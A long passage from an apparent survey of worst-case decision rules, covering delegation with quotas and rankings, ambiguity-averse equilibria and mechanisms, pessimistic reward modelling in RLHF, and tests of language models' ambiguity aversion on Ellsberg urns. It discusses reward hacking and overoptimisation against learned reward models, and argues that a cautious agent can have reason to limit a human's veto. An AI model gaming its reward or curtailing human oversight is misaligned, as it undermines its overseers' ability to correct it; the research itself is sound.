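(The first figure, an addition to the example, comes from a teacher who gives everyone the top grade or everyone the bottom one.) The ranking rule uses two grades: the average quality of the worse of two pupils and the average quality of the better. It achieves a third of the improvement the school could get from a perfectly honest teacher.

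Ranking works because a bias towards high or low grades doesn't change which pupil the teacher wants to grade higher. Suppose the pupils' qualities are 0.3 and 0.6, and the teacher wants every grade to exceed the pupil's quality by λ. Reversing the ranking raises her total loss by 2 × 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, whatever λ is.

The general condition is called increasing differences. For any two grades a₂ > a₁ and qualities θ₂ > θ₁,

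U(a₂ | θ₂) − U(a₁ | θ₂) ≥ U(a₂ | θ₁) − U(a₁ | θ₁).

Every teacher who values a higher grade at least as much for the better pupil as for the worse one does best by ranking honestly. Frankel uses the term "aligned delegation" for rules under which every type of teacher can do best by acting as if she shared the school's preferences.

Giving the teacher more freedom can't improve the worst case if the set of possible preferences is rich enough. Consider a teacher who cares first about the average grade, then about the spread, and so on, and only after all that about the pupils. Under any given set of rules, she will hand out the same collection of grades no matter how good the pupils are, so the school could have fixed that collection itself and let her decide only who gets which grade. Bonuses don't help either, because the school doesn't know how she weighs money against grades, and a bonus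 could have no effect on her grading or determine nearly all of it.

If the school can rule out some kinds of bias, it can give the teacher more freedom. For example, if it knows that she wants to shift every grade by the same unknown amount, it can set a budget that fixes only the total of the grades. With a total of 1 and qualities of 0.3 and 0.6, every such teacher chooses grades of 0.35 and 0.65, and the school's average loss falls to 1/24. But the budget works badly if the school is wrong about the bias. A teacher who likes extreme grades would choose 0 and 1, for an average loss of 1/6, which is twice the loss from ignoring her. If she may also overreact or underreact to differences in quality, Frankel shows that the school should fix both the average and the spread.

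Ranking is impossible when the decisions come one at a time, but the principal can use a quota, a list of actions that the informed person must use once each, in any order. A quota requires more agreement between the two than ranking does. In one of Frankel's examples, each case is equally likely to be 0, ½ or 1, and the informed person has to use a low action once and a high action once. If the first case is ½, the principal wants the low action now, to save the high one, while the informed person wants the opposite. Both have increasing differences, but they disagree about whether an unknown future case is better or worse than a case of ½. This problem disappears if both rank uncertain cases by their average. With two pupils, the best quota then uses grades of 3/8 and 5/8 and achieves 18.75 per cent of the possible improvement.

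Pessimism therefore leads to delegation within limits, and how much this helps depends on the number of decisions. With N simultaneous decisions in the grading example, ranking achieves (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the possible improvement. That is about 82 per cent for ten pupils and 98 per cent for a hundred, but zero for one pupil, since a ranking of one contains no information. The off-switch game has only one decision. If the human in that game might approve everything or veto everything for reasons of her own, asking is never better in the worst case than the better of acting and stopping.

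### Ties between worst cases

Most people who deal with strangers have less control than a principal who can set the rules. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, studies games in which all players choose at the same time and know only which preferences the others might have, not how likely each one is. Nehama therefore starts from Wald's criterion, which ranks actions by their worst outcome.

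Wald's criterion is too coarse. Suppose two people want to meet at one of four places along a street, LL, L, R and RR, with gaps of 10, 9 and 8 between them. Each starts at one of the four places and wants to meet as close to it as possible, but neither knows where the other starts. If the first person will go to LL from some starting points and to RR from others, the second person can't guarantee a meeting anywhere. Every choice then has the same worst outcome, so the criterion ranks them all equally, including L, where the two can't meet. By Nehama's formula, more than 96 per cent of all strategy combinations in this game are equilibria, in which neither person has a reason to change strategy.

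Nehama's alternative, MINthenMAX, compares the worst outcomes first and uses the best outcomes to break ties. The second person then chooses between LL and RR and goes to the closer one. If both people follow this plan, they are in equilibrium, although they will sometimes fail to meet. They are also in equilibrium if both go to a single agreed place wherever they start.

Breaking ties by the second-worst outcome, which might seem more natural for a pessimist, can make the choice depend on irrelevant distinctions. Suppose Alice gets 2 from a Bach concert if Bob also goes, 1 from a Stravinsky concert if he goes to that one, and 0 if they miss each other. Both choices have a worst outcome of 0, so she compares the second-worst outcomes, 2 for Bach and 1 for Stravinsky, and picks Bach. Now suppose she realises that a Bob who likes Stravinsky could support either of two football teams. This splits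 one possibility into two, so the outcomes become 2, 0, 0 for Bach and 0, 1, 1 for Stravinsky, and the second-worst outcome now favours Stravinsky. Nehama shows that MINthenMAX avoids this problem and breaks more ties than any other refinement of Wald's criterion that satisfies three conditions: the choice must not depend on the names of the states, it must not depend on irrelevant distinctions like Bob's football team, and an action that is at least as good in every state must rank at least as high.

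The rule produces an unusual pattern of trade. Suppose a buyer values an item at somewhere between 20 and 40, and a seller values it at somewhere between 10 and 30. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average. One equilibrium uses only the prices 15 and 35:

| | Seller's value is 15 or less, asks 15 | Seller's value is above 15, asks 35 |
|---|---|---|
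| Buyer's value is below 35, offers 15 | Trade at 15 | No trade |
| Buyer's value is 35 or more, offers 35 | Trade at 25 | Trade at 35 |

A buyer with a value of 38 can guarantee a gain of at least 3 by offering 35. A buyer with a value of 30 can't guarantee any gain, so she offers 15 and hopes the seller's value is low enough to accept. She fails to trade with a seller whose value is 20, though both would gain from a price of 25. There are also equilibria with one price, but in this example some buyers or sellers always stay out of them. No equilibrium has more than two prices, because each person considers only the worst and best cases.

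In the hotel example, MINthenMAX would also break the most pessimistic agent's tie between asking and stopping. The agent would ask, because asking has a best case of 45, but it would still stop if asking reduced its payoff even slightly. Another weakness is that some games have no MINthenMAX equilibrium, even if the players can randomise, and Nehama gives a simple two-player example.

### Pessimism and honest reports

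In bargaining, a buyer usually has a reason to understate what an item is worth to her, and a seller has a reason to overstate his cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side has a single prior and isn't sure that trade is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme can both get honest reports and complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

Wolitzky (2016), in *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, asks whether this is still true when the traders use the maxmin rule. Values and costs lie between 0 and 1, and each trader knows the other's average but little else. Suppose the seller's average cost is 0.4 and the buyer's value is 0.8. In Wolitzky's scheme, the buyer's worst case is that the seller's cost is either 0 or equal to the value the buyer reports, and at the higher cost there is nothing to gain from trading. If the buyer reports 0.8, the two costs must be equally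 likely to average 0.4, so she expects to trade half the time. If she reports 0.7, the higher cost must be more likely, and her chance of trading falls to about 43 per cent.

Understating her value therefore loses her some very profitable trades with a seller whose cost is 0. A buyer with a single uniform prior over the seller's cost would lose only trades with sellers whose costs lie between 0.7 and 0.8, and those trades would gain her little.

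To get honest reports, the scheme gives each trader a share of the gains that depends on their own report. With average cost c* and average value v*, the buyer with the highest value and the seller with the lowest cost need these shares:

buyer: 1 − [c*/(1 − c*)] × ln(1/c*)

seller: 1 − [(1 − v*)/v*] × ln(1/(1 − v*))

Wolitzky proves that efficient trade is possible exactly when these shares add up to at most 1, provided the traders' sets of priors include certain two-point distributions. If c* is 0.4 and v* is 0.6, each share is about 39 per cent, so the scheme works. If c* is 0.2 and v* is 0.8, each is about 60 per cent and no scheme works. Traders who are more confident of trading are more tempted to bargain for a better price.

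If the average cost is at least as high as the average value, a simpler rule is enough. The traders use a fixed reference price if both accept it. Otherwise, any worthwhile trade takes place at the reported value or cost of whoever refused. Suppose the average cost c* is 0.6, the average value v* is 0.4 and the reference price is 0.5. A buyer with a value of 0.45 refuses 0.5 and, if she reports honestly, can trade only at 0.45, which gains her nothing. She might get a lower price by reporting 0.4, but in her worst case the seller's cost is certainly 0.6 and no report would help. She is therefore indifferent between lying and being honest. If she broke ties by the best case, as MINthenMAX does, she would understate her value.

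De Castro and Yannelis (2018), in *Uncertainty, efficiency and incentive compatibility*, prove a much more general result. They consider economies in which people's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic. An allocation is efficient if no change could benefit someone without harming anyone else. In these economies, honest reporting is compatible with every efficient allocation if and only if people have maximin preferences. Wolitzky points out that the result depends on completely unrestricted beliefs, an assumption he calls "rather extreme". In the trading example, everyone's worst-case belief is that trade is certain not to happen, so nobody minds telling the truth.

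More pessimism doesn't always make honest, efficient trade easier. If all traders are sure that trade is worthwhile, efficient trade is possible, but it becomes impossible when we add a less favourable prior to which the 1983 theorem applies. Wolitzky also assumes that traders can't protect themselves from ambiguity by randomising their reports, although the reference-price rule doesn't need this assumption.

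Bose and Mutuswami (2012), in *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment*, obtain almost efficient trade with only a little ambiguity. According to Wolitzky, their approach uses several stages and exploits the fact that maxmin traders may change their minds as they learn more. It also requires that the traders can't commit to a plan.

In all these trading results, the person who reports is the pessimist, so an agent can't make a human more honest by being pessimistic itself. To apply these results, the agent would need evidence that she evaluates her own reports by their worst case over a suitable set of priors.

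### A fixed menu for a strategic human

Several of the earlier arguments for asking depend on a shared goal. These include the dominance argument in the off-switch game, the formulas for a human who makes honest errors, and the results for an agent with private information. The mentor guarantees don't depend on a shared goal in the same way, because they compare the agent's reward with whatever the mentor's policy would earn. They still assume the mentor doesn't cause disasters on purpose.

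Frankel's approach can replace some of what is lost. Suppose the purchasing agent is considering two licences, and the value of each to the company is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The department head knows both values. She may want more or fewer licences than the company does, but she would still choose a better licence over a worse one. The table gives the average value to the company under three menus. (The example is an illustration of Frankel's method, not his own.)

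| She may approve | Shares the company's goal | Wants as many as possible | Wants as few as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| At most one | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A maxmin agent that takes all three possibilities seriously would require her to approve exactly one. This guarantees 0.33 but gives up a third of the value that a department head who shared the company's goal would provide.

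The guarantee also depends on what the agent knows about the licences. If their values ran from −1.5 to 0.5, even the better of the two would lose about 0.17 on average, and the agent should buy neither. And if the department head ranked the licences in the reverse of the company's order, perhaps because the seller of the worse one gave her presents, requiring her to approve one would lose the company 0.33 on average in the original example.

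The menu with the best guarantee is the only one that doesn't let the department head reject both licences. If the agent restores that option, a head who dislikes spending will always use it, and the guarantee falls to 0, the same as buying nothing. An agent that suspects strategic answers can therefore have a reason to limit the human's veto, even while it relies on her to choose between the licences.

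## Worst-case scoring with learned reward models

Most of the examples so far start from a list of preferences that a human might have. Developers of language models can't write such a list, because people care about too many features of a response. Instead, they estimate preferences by asking people to compare responses and training a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model scores responses as a stand-in for human preferences. Some researchers apply the worst-case rule to several reward models, or to every reward function that fits the comparisons well enough.

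### Learning a reward from comparisons

A developer gives a language model a prompt, collects two responses, and asks a person which is better. In the usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, the person prefers response a to response b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the reward function that represents the person's preferences. If a's reward is higher by 1, the person picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The developer can then retrain the language model to get high scores, or use best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score.

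Each score is the response's true value plus an error, so choosing the highest score favours responses with large positive errors as well as good responses. If N responses are equally good and their errors are independent and standard normal, the chosen response is overrated by about 1.8 on average when N is 16 and by about 3.0 when N is 500. In practice, a wider search can also make the chosen response worse, because it finds more unusual responses that nobody compared, and the reward model is least reliable on these. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated text as typical results. Researchers call this problem reward hacking or overoptimisation.

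Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured it with a small Llama model on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. Accuracy rose to 79.3 per cent as N increased, then fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512.

Retraining a model against a reward model can do more damage. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about a billion parameters to write summaries, and had a larger model compare them with summaries by humans. The larger model preferred the trained model's summary 25.6 per cent of the time before optimisation against a reward model, and 7.2 per cent after unrestricted optimisation. The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the retrained model often writes things the original model would rarely write. With this penalty, the figure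 was 40.2 per cent.

### From one reward model to a set

Developers can get a set of reward functions by training several models, called an ensemble, on different samples of the comparisons or from different starting points. They can also use a confidence region, which contains every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. In both cases the system usually takes the minimum directly over reward functions, as the robot in Inverse Reward Design did, without assigning them probabilities.

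Suppose three reward models score three outputs. Output C is bad, but all three models make the same mistake about it.

| Output | Scores | Average | Lowest score | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 1 | 6 | 1 | 4.1 |
| B | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 4 | 4.63 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If only A and B are available, taking the average favors A and taking the minimum favors B. Subtracting a multiple of the variance also favors B, because the models' scores for A vary so much. But if C is available, every rule favors it. Taking the minimum protects the system only against errors on which the models disagree.

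Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the models that give an output low scores, but pays a price β for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. With K models and scores r₁ to r_K, the output is then worth

V = −β × ln[(1/K) × Σ exp(−rᵢ/β)].

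When β is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing, and V is close to the average score. As β approaches zero, V approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, V is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. In the example, V is higher for B than for A when β is below about 5. The formula for V is the smooth ambiguity rule with an exponential φ.

The variance penalty can give a lower score than the minimum. If we multiply the variance by 0.5 instead of 0.1, A is worth −3.5, although no model scores it below 1. Hahami and colleagues also note that small ensembles estimate the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71 per cent for five models.

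As with any set of utility functions, the minimum also needs a common zero. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they can't determine this zero, and pessimistic methods set it in different ways. Xu and colleagues measure scores relative to those of a fixed reference model's responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over models trained on different parts of the data, after adjusting each model's score for a response by its scores for other responses to the same prompt.

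### Why the best-fitting reward can choose badly

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give the main theoretical argument for pessimism here in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ · φ, where φ describes the response and θ contains the unknown weights. In a language model, the features could be the activations just before its last layer.

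Let θ̂ be the best-fitting weights. The confidence region contains the weights that are close to θ̂, where closeness depends on which features the comparisons tested. If people often compared responses that differed in some feature, the region is narrow in that direction. If they rarely did, it is wide. The size of the region is set so that it contains the true weights with high probability. A policy whose responses have average features φ(π) is then worth

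V(π) = θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − f × √[(φ(π) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π) − v)].

Here Σ summarises the feature differences that people compared, f is the radius of the region, and v is a reference point that acts as the baseline. The expression equals the policy's lowest reward over the region, measured from v. (The formula requires comparisons that test every direction at least a little. The full version adds a small term to Σ so that this isn't necessary.)

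For instance, suppose the true rewards of responses x, y and z are 1, 0 and −1. People have compared x with y 100 times but z with y only once. Response z had a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If it won, the best fit gives z the highest reward the model allows, say 3, and a system that maximizes the best-fit reward chooses z. Further comparisons of x with y won't correct this error.

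If y is the reference point, the penalty in the formula is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons with y. Suppose it is 0.3 for x and 3 for z. Then x is worth about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and z is worth 3 − 3 = 0, so the pessimistic system correctly chooses x. (The example is an illustration, not theirs.)

Zhu and colleagues prove that this failure can persist no matter how much data there is. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which the best-fitting reward leads to an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1. With high probability, the pessimistic system's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

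This guarantee depends on how well the data cover good behaviour. The bound on the pessimistic system's loss is proportional to

√[(φ(π*) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π*) − v)],

where π* is the best policy. This number is small if people have compared enough responses that differ in the ways that π* differs from the reference point. The data don't have to cover bad policies, because the penalty keeps the system away from them. If they don't cover π*, the system can still nearly match any other policy that they do cover. But it has no guarantee of finding an excellent kind of response that nobody compared with anything.

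The reference point also affects the choice. If we use z as the reference in the example, z is worth 0 with no penalty, while x is worth about −5 and y −6. The pessimistic system then picks z, the response it has the least information about. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common features in the data as the reference, which here means y.

The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features. If confident writing misleads every annotator, the region will narrow around a reward that favours confident writing. The method also doesn't apply directly to a full neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary KL penalty works as a rough substitute, since it keeps the system close to responses that the data cover.

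### Pessimism when choosing among responses

In recent experiments, Yu and colleagues use a simpler form of pessimism that doesn't need several reward models. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the language model's ordinary responses to GSM8K problems. This network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract its prediction error from each response's score, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses most.

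The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the peak over all values of N in brackets.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

The penalty helps on all three tests, although the second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. On the two harder tests, the system does best when it picks the most familiar-looking response without using the reward model, so part of the benefit comes from choosing typical answers. In one case, the penalty moved a wrong, wordy answer from near the top of 1,000 candidates to 996th place, probably because the answer didn't follow the requested format. This kind of caution works well when typical answers are usually right, but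 it would also penalize a better answer that is unusual.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N eventually overoptimises as N grows, and that coverage limits every method of selecting responses. They measure the coverage of a policy π by

C = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the responses y that π produces,

where π₀ is the original model. If ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's responses, no selection method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ × √(C × ε²) compared with every policy whose coverage number is at most C. For example, a policy that always gives a response the original model produces one time in 100 has C = 100. With ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall could be as large as 0.25. The reward model can look accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare responses.

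Their own method penalises large values of C. It resembles the quantilizer, but it penalises the average ratio between its own probability for an action and the trusted one, while the quantilizer limits the largest ratio. They prove that the method's guarantee is the best possible up to constant factors and doesn't deteriorate as N grows. In their GSM8K tests, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative in practice, because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead tunes how hard the system searches, so that it can stop before performance declines.

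### Pessimism when training

Xu and colleagues make the reward model itself pessimistic. They repeatedly take the response that the current reward model scores highest out of 64, and lower its score relative to the reference model's responses. At the same time, they require the reward model to keep fitting the human comparisons. High scores that the comparisons support survive this process, while unsupported ones tend to fall. They then train the summarisation model against the result, with these win rates against human summaries:

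| Reward used in training | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

In the summarisation test, pessimism almost entirely replaced the KL penalty but hardly improved on it, scoring 40.8 per cent against 40.2. Using both was worse than using either alone. Pessimism had a larger advantage in a test on film reviews, where the aim was to write positive text and the true score was known. It scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty. These results come from small models, and another language model judged the summaries.

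The pessimistic model also moved much further from the original than the KL-penalised one did, with a divergence of 114 compared with 9.2. Pessimism about rewards keeps a system close to what the comparisons support, and those can favour responses the original model rarely wrote. A pessimistic system can therefore move far from its old behaviour.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that too much caution early in training makes reward hacking worse later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to stay close to its starting point at three levels of strictness, then optimised each version against the average score of three reward models. Their measure of cumulative damage rose with strictness, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. But three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The strictness setting also changed the penalty used in the later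 phase, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution. They attribute the pattern to strict training making responses less varied, but the three versions had nearly the same entropy (a measure of variety) before the later phase. Some forms of caution may still backfire, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

Much of this work builds on two papers from 2023. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models, and found that taking the minimum or penalizing variance, the two pessimistic rules, reduced reward hacking. The third rule was the average. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models share some errors. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues also reported that the minimum can do worse than the average when the ensemble is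 small or its models are too similar.

Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from reward models that differed before they were trained on human comparisons than from models that differed only in that last stage. This requires several separately trained base models, which takes a lot of compute. Ensembles that need less compute share most of one network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which these ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small adjustments throughout the network than when members differed only in a final layer.

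### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a system can't detect shared errors from the scores alone. Each model's score can be written as the sum of the output's true quality, an error common to all the models, and an error of its own. If the true quality rises by some amount and the common error falls by the same amount, every score stays the same. The three scores of 9 for output C are therefore equally consistent with an excellent output and a terrible one, and no way of combining them can distinguish the two.

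Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding models. If the errors of J models are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, averaging the models reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With ρ = 0.5, this number stays below 2 however many models we add. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

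They also compared several ways of combining five reward models, using 120 maths problems with 32 candidate answers each. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of the problems. Ranking the candidates by their minimum score selected a correct answer for 13 problems, compared with 12 for the average score and 9 for a single model chosen in advance. The difference between the minimum and the average is too small to support a conclusion, especially as the model that wrote the answers was right only 3 per cent of the time. The minimum therefore had no clear advantage, as we would expect if the reward models shared many of their remaining errors.

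To find errors that all the reward models share, a developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as an answer key or human judgments. If the developer treats a noisy measure as the truth, its mistakes look exactly like errors shared by the reward models. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent. When they used two learned judges as the outside measures, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. So outside checks may be least reliable on open-ended tasks, where no answer key exists and human preferences matter most.

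### Training for the worst-off group

The minimum can also range over groups of people instead of models of one person. Suppose 90 per cent of annotators always prefer short answers and 10 per cent always prefer detailed ones. A single reward model treats the minority's choices as noise and scores short answers higher by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A language model optimised against it then gives everyone short answers.

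*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward can't represent such diverse preferences. It uses a separate reward function r_u for each group u and trains one language model to maximise

min over u of [average r_u of the model's responses] − β × (KL divergence from the original model).

The motive is egalitarian. The paper takes the rule from social choice theory, where it means that society should raise the welfare of whoever is worst off.

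In the example, the majority loses more than the minority gains. Suppose each person gets 1 from their preferred style and 0 from the other. If we ignore the KL penalty, the fairest single model gives short answers half of the time, and everyone gets 0.5 on average. Among 100 people, compared with always using the majority's style, the 90 in the majority lose a total of 45 and the ten in the minority gain a total of 5. Because the rule ignores group size, the model would still give short answers half of the time if the minority were one person, and the other 99 people would lose a total of 49.5 for a gain of 0.5. The majority loses less when some responses suit both groups reasonably well, because the model can then use those instead of alternating.

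The result also depends on how the developers divide people into groups and put the groups' rewards on one scale. A model that asked each user which style they liked could give everyone a value of 1. For differences of this kind, asking removes the trade-off between groups, whereas maximizing the minimum reward only spreads the loss more evenly.

### Asking about a disagreement

None of the pessimistic methods above lets the system ask a human before it responds. The system can only choose among responses, so when the reward models disagree about one, it picks another that the data support better. In these methods, pessimism therefore keeps the system near the kinds of response that people have already compared or that the original model usually writes, but it doesn't make the system defer to a human.

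Adding an option to ask might not change this. Suppose only A and B from the earlier table are available, and the system can show A to the human, who accepts A if it is better than B and otherwise gets B. If one of the three models is right and the human never errs, the values are as follows.

| Option | Model 1 right | Model 2 right | Model 3 right | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
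| Give B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 4 |
| Ask | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

A system that averages would accept a penalty of up to 1 for asking. A system that uses the minimum gets 4 from asking and 4 from giving B, so any penalty makes it give B without asking. The two values are equal because B gets its lowest score from the same model that scores A below B. If the second model gave B a 4 and the third gave it a 5, the minimum would be 5 for asking and 4 for giving B, and this system would also accept a penalty of up to 1. Whether it asks therefore depends on which model gives the safe response its lowest score, as well as on how much the models disagree about the risky one.

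Researchers have more often used disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect for training. Zhu and colleagues note that their confidence region could be used this way, by asking people to compare the two responses whose difference in features the existing data cover worst. This would shrink the region where it is widest.

The evidence that such questions help is weak so far. In 2022, Gleave and Irving used disagreement within an ensemble of language reward models to choose training comparisons, but this did no better than choosing at random. Afrin and Shihab report that the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Afrin and Shihab's own pilot, which also selected training data by disagreement, was too small to show a benefit or rule one out. In a separate 2026 paper cited by Hahami and colleagues, Xu and colleagues use a reward model's uncertainty to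 pass hard cases to a stronger language model, so the extra judgment doesn't come from a human.

Even if these questions worked well, they would miss output C, because the models agree about it. Random checks by humans could find it. If one output in 100 has an error of this kind and the humans recognise it, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

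## What trained language models do when preferences are unclear

In the systems described so far, a designer specified the cautious rule. A language model gets its behaviour from training, and nobody gives it a set of priors. Neth grants that nothing in the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, "obviously corresponds" to a decision rule such as maximising expected utility, but he assumes for the sake of argument that such rules describe AI agents. We can only find out whether the maxmin rule describes a trained model by looking at what it chooses.

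### What would count as evidence

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem defines a maxmin agent by its choices alone, but a language model can look ambiguity-averse for other reasons. It might be risk-averse, have a single pessimistic prior, have learned to refuse when in doubt, or be reacting to a particular phrase.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices between Ellsberg-style urns, then fitted a statistical model of an agent with one prior. The statistical model's parameter α measures how reliably the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 to 52 as Helzner raised the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, from 0 to 1.5. Claude's α showed no clear trend. It is hard to tell ambiguity aversion from pessimistic beliefs or noise with this method,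 because the statistical model could fit an ambiguity-averse language model's choices with either a high α and pessimistic beliefs or a low α. Helzner therefore draws no conclusion about ambiguity aversion and recommends statistical models with explicit parameters for it, such as maxmin expected utility.

Better-chosen bets can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose one urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and another holds 50 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The language model chooses an urn for a bet on red, then an urn for a bet on black. A winning bet pays $30 from the known urn and $31 from the unknown one. If the model picks the known urn both times, no single prior can explain its choices, even with risk aversion. Under any prior, at least one colour has a probability of one half or more in the unknown urn, so a bet on that colour there offers a bigger prize at no worse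 odds. Without the extra dollar, a model with a prior of one half would be indifferent, and could pick the known urn twice out of habit.

The tester can detect a learned dislike of anything called "unknown" by adding that the second urn holds at least 30 red balls. A maxmin agent would then bet on red from that urn, since its chance of winning is at least 60 per cent. A model that avoids the word would stay with the 50 per cent chance. In some questions the model should already hold the unknown bet, so that doing nothing keeps the ambiguity. The tester should also vary the order of the options, the colours and the phrasing.

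Certainty-independence needs a further check. Suppose the unknown urn holds 50 balls, of which between 15 and 35 are red. An agent that takes the minimum over this range treats a $30 bet on red as a 30 per cent chance of $30. The tester can find this figure by varying a known chance of $30 in small steps until the agent's choice switches. Now add a coin toss to both options, so that heads gives the original option and tails pays a sure $30. A maxmin agent still switches at 30 per cent. An agent that follows the smooth rule, with a square-root φ and equal weights on the two extreme mixes, would switch at 47.9 per cent without the coin and 49.3 per cent with it. Random variation in a model's answers could hide such a small shift.

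Hedging is easier to detect. If heads leads to a bet on red and tails leads to a bet on black from the same urn, rather than to a sure $30, the model has a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn's mix of colours. A maxmin agent would value this combined bet at 50 per cent, even though it values the bets on red and black at 30 per cent each. An agent with one prior would value the combined bet at the average of its values for the two bets.

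Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested people's choices against all the axioms behind subjective expected utility together. The choices were as consistent with expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known, but individuals differed considerably. Anyone testing a language model should likewise expect to need many related choices and be wary of generalising from one model to another.

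### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Few experiments on language models come close to this standard. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct result. It put sixteen classic questions from psychology to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. The ambiguity question was adapted from a pair in Ellsberg's paper that ask people to choose between an urn with a known mix of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix, first for a bet on red and then for a bet on black. Each model was asked 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the ambiguity-averse answer every time.

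The four models agreed more on this question than on any other about preferences. On loss aversion, for example, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always gave the answer that expected utility theory recommends, while the other two mostly gave the typical human answer. Asking about both colours also rules out most single priors as an explanation. But Ellsberg offered the same prize from either urn, so a model with a prior of one half could make the same choices by always breaking ties in favour of the known urn. Ellsberg's famous example may also have been in the models' training data. And a hundred runs of one prompt measure how repeatable an answer is, not whether it survives rewording.

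Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied more of the wording in *Sparks of Rationality*. They tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball paid a prize, such as $30, and drawing a black ball paid nothing. They used several templates, changed the size of the prize and randomised the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, far more often than people usually do. One version of Olmo3-7B mostly chose according to the order of the options, which made it seem indifferent to ambiguity.

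Risk aversion probably doesn't explain why at least one of these models chose the known urn. When the odds were known and Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. However, only red ever paid in the urn test, so a model that put the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn at 45 per cent would also pick the known urn every time. Tak and colleagues tested independence separately, but with known odds and an instruction to maximise money, so that test doesn't show whether a model hedges against ambiguity.

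Telling Qwen3-4B to act sad made it slightly more averse to the unknown urn, while adding a "sadness" signal to its internal activations made it less averse. The urns hadn't changed, so an agent programmed to follow the maxmin rule would have made the same choices throughout.

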